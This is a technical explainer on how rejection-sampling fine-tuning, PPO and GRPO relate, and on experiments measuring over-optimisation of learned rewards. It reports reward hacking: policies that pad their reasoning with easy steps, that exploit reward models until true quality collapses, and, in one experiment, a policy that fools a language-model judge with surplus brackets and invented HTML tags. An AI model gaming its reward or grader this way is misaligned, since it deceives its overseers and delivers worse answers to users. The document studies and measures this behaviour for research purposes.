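The second completion's first step scores above the group's mean of 0.65, but that step's tokens still get a negative advantage because a poor step follows. Adding up the scores also makes the advantage depend on the number of steps. An extra step that scores above the mean raises the advantage of every token before it, so the policy can gain by padding its reasoning with easy steps.

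## What each of the three updates maximises

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, PPO and GRPO all update the policy with a weighted sum of log-probability gradients. Shao and colleagues write them in a common form:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\right]$$

Here $D$ is the source of the completions and $c_t$ is a coefficient computed from the reward. Supervised fine-tuning uses completions written by people and a coefficient of 1. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning uses completions from the starting model or the current policy, with a coefficient of 1 for those it keeps and 0 for the rest. PPO's coefficient is the token's advantage. GRPO's coefficient is the completion's advantage plus $\beta(u_t - 1)$, where $u_t$ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. The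 added term comes from GRPO's KL term. The PPO and GRPO coefficients hold for the first update from a batch, when every probability ratio is 1.

Suppose a batch contains the answers A, B, C and D once each, with scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the policy still equals the reference model:

| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best of four | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep scores of 1 or more | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
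| PPO, exact value model | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| GRPO | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |

An answer with a coefficient of 0 can still become less likely, because probabilities sum to 1 and raising A's probability lowers the others. With one logit per answer, training on the best of four random samples changes the logits on average in proportion to 0.24 for A, 0.22 for B, −0.09 for C and −0.37 for D. PPO's expected update is the policy gradient calculated earlier, which is 0.2 for A, 0.2 for B, 0 for C and −0.4 for D. The two methods' updates therefore point in almost the same direction at first, although best-of-4 never uses a negative coefficient.

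### Pass-or-fail rewards

With a verifier, it is possible to work out exactly which quantity each update increases. Let $p$ be the policy's pass rate on a prompt and $v$ the reward, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Assume fresh samples from the current policy, no KL term and no division by length. If the trainer keeps every success and takes one gradient step, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}[v\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)] = \sum_y v(x,y)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla p$$

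This is the plain policy gradient, so a single step of fine-tuning on every fresh success is REINFORCE under another name. Now suppose the trainer averages over each prompt's successes, so that every prompt counts equally however many completions passed:

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\mid \text{pass}] = \frac{\nabla p}{p} = \nabla\log p$$

In a large GRPO group, the mean reward is close to $p$ and the standard deviation is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The subtracted mean has no effect on average, which leaves

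$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{v-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right] = \frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\left(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\right)$$

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive all three. Each function rises with $p$, so for a single prompt the three average updates point the same way. They differ in how much weight they give to different prompts:

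| Update | Climbs | Weight on ∇p at p = 0.1 | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every success | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal weight per prompt | log p | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √p | 3.3 | 2 | 3.3 |

GRPO's weight of 3.3 at pass rates of 0.1 and 0.9 is consistent with Bay and Yearick's finding that evenly split prompts get its largest updates, because $\nabla p$ equals $p(1-p)$ times the contrast between passing and failing completions. Equal weighting per prompt multiplies that contrast by 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 at pass rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, so it concentrates on hard prompts.

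Small groups weaken these differences. A trainer who filters $M$ completions learns nothing when all of them fail, so the weight under equal weighting is the chance of at least one pass, $1-(1-p)^M$, divided by $p$. With eight completions and a pass rate of 1%, that weight is 7.7 instead of 100, and GRPO's is 2.6 instead of 10. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the filtered update with $M$ samples climbs exactly

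$$\sum_{k=1}^{M}\frac{1}{k}\,\text{pass@}k$$

where pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts passes. Sampling more completions therefore changes the objective itself, moving it closer to $\log p$, as well as reducing noise.

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to $p$ itself, since a policy flexible enough to pass every prompt maximises all of them. They compare the choice to choosing between two standard classifier losses, where the better one depends on the task. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports evidence that the choice matters in practice. Its method maximises nearly the same function as the filtered update, while RLOO maximises $p$. In a maze task with a 3-million-parameter model, the method did better with 4 completions per prompt than RLOO did with 128. The two positions are compatible because training usually stops well short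 of the shared maximum.

That method also gives failed completions a coefficient of −1. Whether to use failures and how to weight prompts are therefore separate choices.

### Two targets for learned scores

A reward model gives graded scores, so there is no pass rate to maximise, but we can compare the distributions that the methods aim for. Fine-tuning on the best of $n$ samples from a fixed reference model trains the model to imitate a fixed distribution. When no two completions have the same score, *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives this distribution's density relative to the reference model as $nF(y)^{n-1}$, where $F(y)$ is the share of reference completions that score no higher than $y$. For the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, the relative density is $e^{r/\beta}/Z$. The two are equal if the reward is $\log F(y)$ and $\beta = 1/(n-1)$, so best-of-$n$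 acts as though the reward were the logarithm of a completion's percentile.

This matters when the reward model makes a large mistake. Best-of-$n$ can make a completion at most $n$ times as likely as it was under the reference model, whereas the exponential weighting has no such limit. Suppose we add to the four-answer example a garbled text with reference probability one in a million, and the reward model wrongly gives it a score of 20. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy generates that text more than 99% of the time, while best-of-4 picks it at most four times in a million. PPO can reinforce the text only after sampling it, so the danger grows with the length of training.

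PPO's penalised reward has the exponential optimum as its target. GRPO's original form approaches it only approximately, because its KL term pushes along the gradient of the swapped divergence. With one-token answers and no division by the standard deviation, setting GRPO's expected coefficient to zero for every answer gives

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\lambda - r(x,y)}$$

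where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. For the four answers with $\beta = 1$:

| Distribution | A | B | C | D | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Best of 4 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 1.08 |
| PPO's target | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| GRPO's target | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 1.18 |

GRPO's target gives the best answer more probability than the exponential optimum does, but it also gives more to the worst one. Dividing the reward by its standard deviation changes the target again, because this rescales the reward separately for each prompt without rescaling the KL penalty. Subtracting the penalty from the reward, as in PPO, and skipping the division recovers the exponential optimum.

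### The direction of the KL divergence

The methods also differ in how they measure distance from their targets. Let $q$ be the distribution of the kept completions. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) proves that minimising the supervised loss is the same as minimising the forward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)$. KL-penalised reinforcement learning minimises the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, as the derivation of the optimum showed. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the reference model as a prior and $\pi^*$ as that prior updated on the rewards.

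The forward divergence is infinite if the policy gives zero probability to any answer that the target can produce. The reverse divergence penalises a policy only for answers it gives probability to. In the example, a policy that always answers A has a reverse divergence of 0.85 from $\pi^*$, while its forward divergence is infinite. People therefore call the forward direction mode-covering and the reverse direction mode-seeking. If the policy can match its target exactly, both divergences are zero when it does, so the direction matters only when the policy doesn't match the target.

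*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives an example small enough to calculate exactly. The completions are three-token sequences over a three-token vocabulary, and a sequence passes if its first and last tokens match. The starting model produces a passing sequence 35% of the time. The ideal target is the starting model restricted to passing sequences, but the trained policy cannot reproduce it because it conditions only on the previous token.

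With the KL-penalised objective and $\beta = 0.2$, the policy put 97% of its probability on three of the nine passing sequences, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it put 97% on a single one. A policy from the same family that minimised the forward divergence kept far more variety but passed only 39% of the time. Dymetman presents the concentration on a few sequences as a failure, which it is if the aim is variety, but a user who wants a correct answer would hardly accept a 39% pass rate. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) use a family of divergences between the forward and reverse divergences to choose the balance between variety and correctness, and report the best coverage of any method they compared on a set of theorems to prove in Lean.

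A policy can also lose variety because the optimal policy for the objective has little variety. Suppose two completions are equally likely under the reference model and their scores differ by 0.2. According to the Bradley–Terry model, people would prefer the better one 55% of the time. With $\beta = 0.05$, the optimal policy generates it 55 times as often as the other. GX-Chen et al. (2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the objective produces such collapse whatever algorithm optimises it. They rescale the rewards to spread probability over all the good answers.

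Variety also depends on when the trainer draws the samples. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) notes that on-policy REINFORCE updates two equally rewarded correct answers in proportion to their current probabilities. Suppose these answers start at 50% and 5%, with one wrong answer at 45%. If training changes the three answers' logits in very small steps, with no KL penalty, the ratio between the correct answers grows from 10:1 to about 80:1 when the pass rate reaches 99%. Gradient ascent on $p$, $\log p$ or $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ follows the same path at different speeds. On average, rejection-sampling fine-tuning that resamples after every small step therefore narrows the policy just as GRPO does. Fitting one fixed batch of filtered samples preserves the 10:1 ratio, as does the KL-penalised optimum.

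A mode-covering loss can help a model keep several kinds of good answer without preserving its old skills. Lambert notes that stretching the policy to cover a new target can pull probability away from what it already did well, even though one might expect less forgetting with this loss. Reinforcement learning can shift the policy towards the target and leave the rest largely undisturbed.

### Is GRPO filtered supervised fine-tuning?

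Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues argue in *RL in Name Only?* (2025) that GRPO amounts to repeated supervised fine-tuning on filtered samples. In reinforcement learning generally, an action can change the situation in unpredictable ways, and the learner must work out which of many actions earned a later reward. When a language model writes text, each action just appends a token to the prompt, the reward comes at the end, and GRPO credits every token equally. The whole completion then acts as a single choice, as in a contextual bandit.

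They drop the KL term, assume that no ratio reaches the clipping limits and use a pass-or-fail reward. All passing completions in a group then share one positive coefficient, and all failing ones share one negative coefficient. Their simplified method replaces these coefficients with +1 and −1 and skips groups in which all completions passed or all failed. It scored about the same as GRPO on school mathematics problems.

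Davis and Recht explain why this should work. They prove that if a completion's coefficient depends only on whether it passed and on how many others in its group passed, the average update is a gradient ascent step on some function of $p$. With coefficients of +1 and −1, that function is $2p$ before any groups are skipped, so the simplified method and GRPO move in the same direction for each prompt and differ only in the weight they give it. *NFT* (2025) introduces a supervised method that also learns from failures, and proves it equivalent to GRPO when every update uses fresh samples.

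The name "filtered supervised fine-tuning" is misleading, however, because ordinary filtering discards failures, while this method trains the policy to make them less likely. It is REINFORCE with rewards of +1 and −1. The argument does not cover PPO with a useful value model, which gives different tokens different credit, or learned rewards, whose graded scores produce a range of coefficients instead of two.

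Even the failures are dispensable when the update is averaged over fresh samples, because they act as a baseline, but they matter more in finite batches. Samineni and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. Training on successes alone gave 53.6%, compared with 65.9% for successes and failures and 71.4% for GRPO. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, successes alone did best. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that training on successes alone quickly reduced entropy, which limited later exploration. But they also found that prompts on which every completion failed significantly damaged the model in their REINFORCE runs, and they attribute most of GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE to GRPO ignoring such prompts.

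Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, studied the role of failures in a symbol-rewriting task where a program can check every step. Models trained on successes alone took many more invalid steps than models trained with GRPO. They attribute this to fine-tuning copying every step of a successful completion, including any invalid steps that did not help. GRPO weights a step in proportion to the share of passing completions that contain it minus the share of failing completions that contain it.

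This explanation is incomplete. Suppose half of all completions pass, and an invalid step appears in 20% of the passing completions and 40% of the failing ones. The step then appears in 30% of all completions but only 20% of the filtered data, so fine-tuning on successes makes it rarer too. The difference Abdulsalam and colleagues observed must come from something the average leaves out, probably the small number of successes per prompt or repeated training on them.

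Their results also count against Samineni and colleagues' broader suggestion that such training may only refine abilities the model already has. On the 32 hardest test problems, the starting model solved none in 1,024 attempts each, while the GRPO-trained model reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts. A single filtering step can only change how likely the model's existing outputs are, but each round of sampling starts from an updated policy, so rare steps can become common enough to combine in one solution.

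The methods differ more when each batch is used for several updates. The supervised loss keeps a coefficient of 1 on each success until the model has fitted it, whereas GRPO's clipping sets the coefficient to zero once a token's probability has risen by a set fraction. The difference is greater for failures. The log-probability of a failure has no lower limit, so a fixed coefficient of −1 keeps pushing it down indefinitely. GRPO multiplies its coefficient by the probability ratio, which shrinks as the token becomes less likely, and clipping then sets the coefficient to zero. Xiong and colleagues added ratios and clipping to RAFT to make RAFT++, which learned faster and reached higher final accuracy. Adding the ratios without clipping made RAFT worse.

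The baseline also stops cancelling when samples are stale, meaning that an earlier version of the policy generated them. With one logit per completion, the average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ over old samples is $\pi_{\text{old}} - \pi_\theta$ instead of zero. Subtracting a positive baseline without correcting for the sampling therefore pushes the policy away from the older policy, whether or not that improves the reward. *F-TIS* (2026) reports that, in practice, stale successes still give the policy something to move towards, but stale failures can drive it into gibberish. Leaving the most outdated failures out of the update, while still counting them in the group mean, prevented collapse.

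Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is less affected by old samples, but it still gains from fresh ones. In experiments by Shao et al., sampling from the current policy helped little early in training but much more later. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) points out that the filtered methods in Samineni et al. and Xiong et al. both resample from the current policy at every iteration. Their results therefore do not show that one round of fine-tuning on a fixed set of successes can replace GRPO.

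## Experiments that measure over-optimisation of a learned reward

Training raises the reward model's scores by design, so we cannot tell from a rising score whether the text is getting better. To detect over-optimisation, an experimenter needs a second measure of quality that is not used in training. Human judgements would work, but plotting a smooth curve would require many of them at every point.

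### A reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided that cost by using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They treated its score as the true quality. The gold model labelled pairs of completions, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored the results with both models. Because gold scores need no human raters, they could track the gold score throughout the optimisation.

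Their gold model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, and the proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. In the main experiments, each proxy was trained on 90,000 comparisons, and the policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model fine-tuned on human demonstrations. They optimised against each proxy with PPO and with best-of-n sampling.

The experiment measures the gap between a proxy and the gold model that labels its data, but not the gap between those labels and what people want. Labellers sometimes choose a text that only appears to do what they asked, and a gold model trained on their choices can learn to reward such texts. A policy that produces them would then count as a success in this experiment. Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models may resemble one another. Their gold and proxy models all came from the GPT-3 family, so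 they may all miss flaws that people would notice. The labels were also unusually consistent, because they always favoured the completion with the higher gold score, whereas people often disagree. The amount of optimisation that proved safe here is therefore a poor guide to what is safe with human labels.

### What selection does on its own

Some disappointment is built into choosing by a noisy score. Suppose a completion's score is its true quality $q$ plus an independent error $e$, both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The score then has variance 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77, so the best-scoring of 16 completions has a score of about 1.77 × 1.41, or 2.5. Its expected quality follows from an identity that Gao and colleagues prove for this case:

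$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid q+e=s] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}\,s$$

Quality accounts for half of the variance, so it contributes 1.25, or half of the winner's score. The other half is error that happened to raise the score. Choosing by true quality would have gained 1.77.

More selection never lowers average quality in this model. The best of 1,000 completions has an average score of 4.6 and an average quality of 2.3, so the gap has widened but quality is still rising. A fall in quality must have another cause, which could be that the policy moves into text unlike the reward model's training data. For example, if the longer answer was better in every comparison the reward model saw, it may still give longer answers higher scores when the extra words no longer help.

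Another possible cause is heavy-tailed error, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not nearly as rare as under a normal distribution. Suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^2$. One completion in 100 million then has an error above 10,000. Let the policy move 1% of its probability onto such completions and otherwise stay as it was. The mean score rises by more than 100, while the KL divergence is only

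$$0.01\log\frac{0.01}{10^{-8}} + 0.99\log 0.99 \approx 0.13$$

Quality does not improve, because the errors are unrelated to it. Putting a smaller share of the probability on larger errors raises the score without limit while the divergence approaches zero, so no KL penalty of this form prevents this. With normally distributed error, the same change would produce a divergence of about 500,000.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves in general that when the reward model's error is heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward but are no better than the starting model. Best-of-$n$ also fails under heavy-tailed error if $n$ is large enough, because the completion with the highest reward is then nearly always the one with the largest error. The reward models examined in the paper had errors consistent with light tails, and the paper proves that for such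 errors, loosening the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit. But even a light-tailed error can lower quality if it depends on the kind of text, as in the length example.

### The fitted curves for best-of-n and PPO

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score rose at first and later fell, under both best-of-n and PPO. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gold score:

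$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to the starting quality at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For PPO, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to the starting quality at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. PPO's decline is more gradual in these units, but its formula can't hold near $d = 0$, where the slope is infinite.

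Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, a divergence of about 6, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, a divergence of about 10. The support for their PPO formula is weaker because they tried several and kept the one that extrapolated best.

These are averages over many prompts, and results on single prompts can be erratic. When a prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water, the policy's best-of-10 answer was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. At $n = 100$, a 12-million-parameter proxy selected a rambling answer about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. At $n = 30{,}000$, it selected a pothole, which scored higher under the gold model than the sponge.

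Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$, so quality peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, once there were more than about 2,000. On held-out pairs, proxies trained on 2,000 comparisons had an average loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Four passes over the same 2,000 reduced the loss only to 0.684, but training on 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. A 6-billion-parameter policy started better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but its quality peaked at almost the same divergence.

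PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain, and more to over-optimise to the same degree. Best-of-n stays near the starting policy, and its divergence grows like $\log n$. PPO builds each update on the last, and its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The plots use a formula for best-of-n that Beirami and colleagues later showed to be an upper bound, so the true difference is, if anything, larger.

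A policy can change its wording in ways that increase KL divergence without affecting either the proxy or the gold score. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare methods, and it does not show that PPO is the worse optimiser. At equal proxy scores, PPO and best-of-n look much more alike. PPO begins with a larger gap between the proxy and gold scores but peaks at a higher gold score. The comparison covers best-of-n sampling without fine-tuning on the selected samples, so it applies at most to the first round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

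Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty because adding one did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence from the initial policy. It raised only the proxy score. When Gao and colleagues strengthened the penalty, the policy stopped sooner on the same curve of gold score against divergence, as it would have if they had ended the run early. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings, and PPO's clipping already slows the policy's movement.

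The PPO formula also gives a rough value for collecting new comparisons during training. Suppose the trainer refits the reward model at $k$ equally spaced points, so that each stage covers a distance $d/k$ with a fresh proxy. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the total is

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d) + \beta d\log k$$

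The last term, the benefit of refitting, grows only with the logarithm of $k$, so the first few refits help the most. This result is calculated from the fitted curve, and Gao and colleagues did not test it. It suggests why Shao and colleagues' iterative GRPO, which keeps updating the reward model, could be worth the extra work.

### How far a number of comparisons goes

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain in true quality grows like

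$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

The two parts are separate limits. Best-of-n has a divergence of about $\log n$, and the largest of $n$ standard normal draws is about $\sqrt{2\log n}$, so a divergence of $K$ allows a gain of about $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations. The data also impose a limit, because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ completions. In the model that Aouad and colleagues analyse, qualities are independent, so the comparisons give no information about any other completion, and a policy can do no better than pick the best of those $2M$. By the same formula, this limits the gain to about $\sqrt{2\log 2M}$. Optimising much beyond $K \approx \log M$ increases divergence to pursue differences that the data cannot support.

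The law implies severely diminishing returns. Ignoring constants, doubling the achievable gain requires raising $M$ to the fourth power, for instance from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. Real reward models generalise from one completion to similar ones, but the independence assumption rules this out, so the theory alone is weak evidence of how they behave.

Aouad and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' design at a larger scale. The gold reward model, a 70-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.3, labelled completions from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The proxies were Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Using different model families for the gold and proxy models makes shared errors less likely. For each trained proxy, Aouad and colleagues found the highest average gold score that best-of-$n$ reached on 128 new prompts,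 with $n$ up to 8,192.

With the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variance in those peaks. Lines in $\sqrt{M}$ and $M$ explained 80% and 57%, so returns clearly diminish about as sharply as a logarithm. The square root is less certain, because a line in $\log M$ explained 99.0% and a statistical test could not distinguish the two. For the larger proxies with exact labels, the square root fitted better by the same test. The fits explained 97.0% to 99.2% of the variance with exact labels, and 94.7% to 96.3% when Aouad and colleagues instead drew labels at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which changed a third of them. The second range is a little below the one in the paper's abstract.

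The experiment has two limitations. Each prompt always contributed 300 comparisons, so $M$ grew only as the number of prompts rose from two to a thousand. The curve may therefore reflect the value of more varied prompts as much as that of more comparisons. Also, Aouad and colleagues trained no policy. Besides best-of-n, they tested an idealised form of KL-penalised training by reweighting 8,192 completions from the starting model according to $e^{r/\beta}$. Reweighting cannot reach text outside that sample, while PPO and GRPO keep sampling from the policy as it changes. The study therefore supports a limit on the improvement a given amount of data can produce, but it is weaker evidence of how badly a long training run can end.

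### GRPO against a learned reward

GRPO, like any other method, can over-optimise a reward model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model trained using GRPO with a generative reward model that compares two answers in text. In the first version of the recipe, the policy's rating on held-out prompts peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the reward model. With a later version, the rating kept improving throughout training.

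Controlled experiments from 2026 test remedies for over-optimisation. Two of them use Dr. GRPO, the GRPO variant that does not divide by the standard deviation, and both still measure over-optimisation against a gold reward.

Ono and colleagues, who blame over-optimisation on advantages with the wrong sign, measure how little the reward model would have to change for a sign to flip. A reward model's last layer is linear, so its score is $w\cdot h + b$, where $h$ is a vector of features of the completion. If $\bar h$ is the group's average feature vector, the advantage is $A = w\cdot(h-\bar h)$, and the smallest change to $w$ that brings it to zero has length

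$$\Delta = \frac{|A|}{\lVert h - \bar h\rVert}$$

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta$. Suppose a completion has an advantage of 0.5 and $\epsilon = 0.1$. If its features lie at a distance of 2 from the group average, $\Delta$ is 0.25 and the multiplier is 0.6. At a distance of 10, $\Delta$ is 0.05 and the multiplier is −1, so training makes the completion less likely despite its positive advantage. The method sets $\epsilon$ from the batch so that a chosen share of the completions gets a negative multiplier. In one set of runs, that share was 40%.

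The table gives the percentage of completions at the end of training that the gold model preferred to a reference answer. The gold model was an 8-billion-parameter reward model for the 1- and 1.5-billion-parameter policies and GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger ones. Of the earlier remedies, UWO uses an ensemble of reward models, BSPO keeps the policy near behaviour that the data support, and AdvPO optimises against a pessimistic reward.

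| Task and policy | Before | Dr. GRPO | Best earlier remedy | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 47.0 (AdvPO) | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 78.3 (BSPO) | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 69.1 (AdvPO) | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 90.0 (AdvPO) | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 (UWO) | 48.6 |
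| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 48.6 (AdvPO) | 50.8 |

On the instruction task, Dr. GRPO left both policies worse than before training. SignCert-PO avoided this, but it did no better than Dr. GRPO in summarisation with Qwen2.5 1.5B. With the 3-billion-parameter models, its lead over the next-best method was within the variation between seeds. Several baselines were run only once. Ono and colleagues also chose every method's settings by the gold model's win rate, but no gold model is available when training on real preferences.

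The measurements during training are more informative than the final ranking. With Dr. GRPO on Pythia 1B, the proxy's accuracy on the policy's own completions fell towards 50%, the level of random guessing, as the policy drifted, while with SignCert-PO it stayed around 60%. The gold score under Dr. GRPO peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Stopping at the peak would have avoided most of this decline, but the gold score would still have been lower than SignCert-PO's. Both methods collapsed at the smallest KL coefficient tested, 0.001, so SignCert-PO's reweighting does not replace the KL penalty.

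Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model's false peaks tend to be sharp, meaning that a small change in the text causes a large jump in the score. They penalise the squared length of the policy gradient, which steers training towards flatter regions. To estimate the penalty, they compute the gradient, move the weights slightly along it, compute the gradient again on the same completions and take the difference. In one set of runs, this lengthened the policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent sampling.

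One experiment used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models to follow instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano provided the preferences used to fit the reward model and also judged the final answers. The 3-billion-parameter policy won 26.3% of comparisons with reference answers before reinforcement learning. It won 44.2% after training without any penalty, 52.8% with a KL penalty, and 59.2% with gradient regularisation and no KL penalty. For the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, the corresponding figures were 20.6%, 21.7%, 27.6% and 29.2%.

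The benefit of the KL penalty contradicts what Gao and colleagues found for PPO. Ackermann and colleagues stopped every run early based on its win rate during training, so early stopping doesn't explain the benefit. The difference may arise because they made one update per batch. Clipping then has no effect, so only the penalty limited how far the policy moved. Comparing both algorithms with the same reward model would settle this, but neither group did so. For now, the evidence supports the claim that a KL penalty is no better than early stopping only in Gao and colleagues' setting.

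Ackermann and colleagues also compared a reward that can be fooled with one that is much harder to fool, on the same task. They trained policies on school mathematics problems from GSM8K, in one case with a rule that checked the final answer and its format, and in the other with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model prompted to grade the solution against the correct answer. These are percentages of test problems solved:

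| Policy | Training | Rule-based reward | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B (3.0 before) | No penalty | 52.1 | 20.7 |
| | KL penalty | 44.2 | 24.2 |
| | Gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B (37.5 before) | No penalty | 72.9 | 1.9 |
| | KL penalty | 72.4 | 55.5 |
| | Gradient regularisation | 75.7 | 67.8 |

Without a KL penalty, the larger policy solved 73% of the problems when trained on the rule and 2% when trained on the judge. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy learned to fool the judge by adding surplus brackets and invented HTML tags. The penalty prevented the collapse with the judge, but it made little difference or did harm with the rule, so testing with the rule alone would have given a reason to drop it. The judge was a general model following instructions, not a reward model fitted to comparisons, but a policy can learn to fool either.

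The theory behind gradient regularisation supports it less firmly than these results do. The theory assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, whereas text is made of discrete tokens. It also does not cover a reward model that is wrong over a broad, flat region. For example, favouring flat regions would not help if the reward model scored all long answers slightly too high.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward model that predicts a range for each score, with a wider range meaning more uncertainty. GRPO then reduces the advantages of completions with wide ranges. In the paper's motivating example, the prompt asks for a brief tip. A good answer scores 8, and a padded answer full of buzzwords wrongly scores 20. The group of four has a mean score of 9, so before any reduction GRPO gives the good answer an advantage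 of −0.15 and the padded one 1.66.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation shrinks the wrong score's advantage here, although they blame GRPO's standardisation for amplifying it. Without the division, the good answer's advantage would be −1 and the wrongly scored answer's would be 11. With it, no advantage in a group of four can exceed $\sqrt{3}$, about 1.73. This limits one outlier's effect on a batch, although the division also exaggerates near-ties. The good answer's advantage is negative because GRPO subtracts the group mean. Without the division, such baseline errors average out over many groups, but the reward model's bias towards buzzwords does not.

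The proposed weighting could still help, since it reduces the influence of scores with high estimated uncertainty. It also shrinks the whole update when most of the spread in a group is noise, as it should when responses are nearly tied. But no training run supports the abstract's claim that the weighting reduces reward hacking. The experiments test only whether the uncertainty estimates identify the reward model's more reliable predictions. On the half of the test examples with the lowest estimated uncertainty, the reward model explained 54.3% of the variance in helpfulness ratings, compared with 52.7% for the best alternatives, and the gains on two other datasets were also about two to three percentage points. Pan and colleagues leave the effect on GRPO training to future work, including whether the estimates remain reliable when the policy moves away from the calibration data.

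### Collapse under hand-written rewards

*Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on a formula that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, and ignored whether the answer was right. On 320 yes-or-no legal questions, the share of completions with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%, and accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, even though a KL penalty was applied throughout training. Because the reward was a formula and not a learned model, the experiment illustrates over-optimisation but doesn't measure how fast a learned reward model fails.

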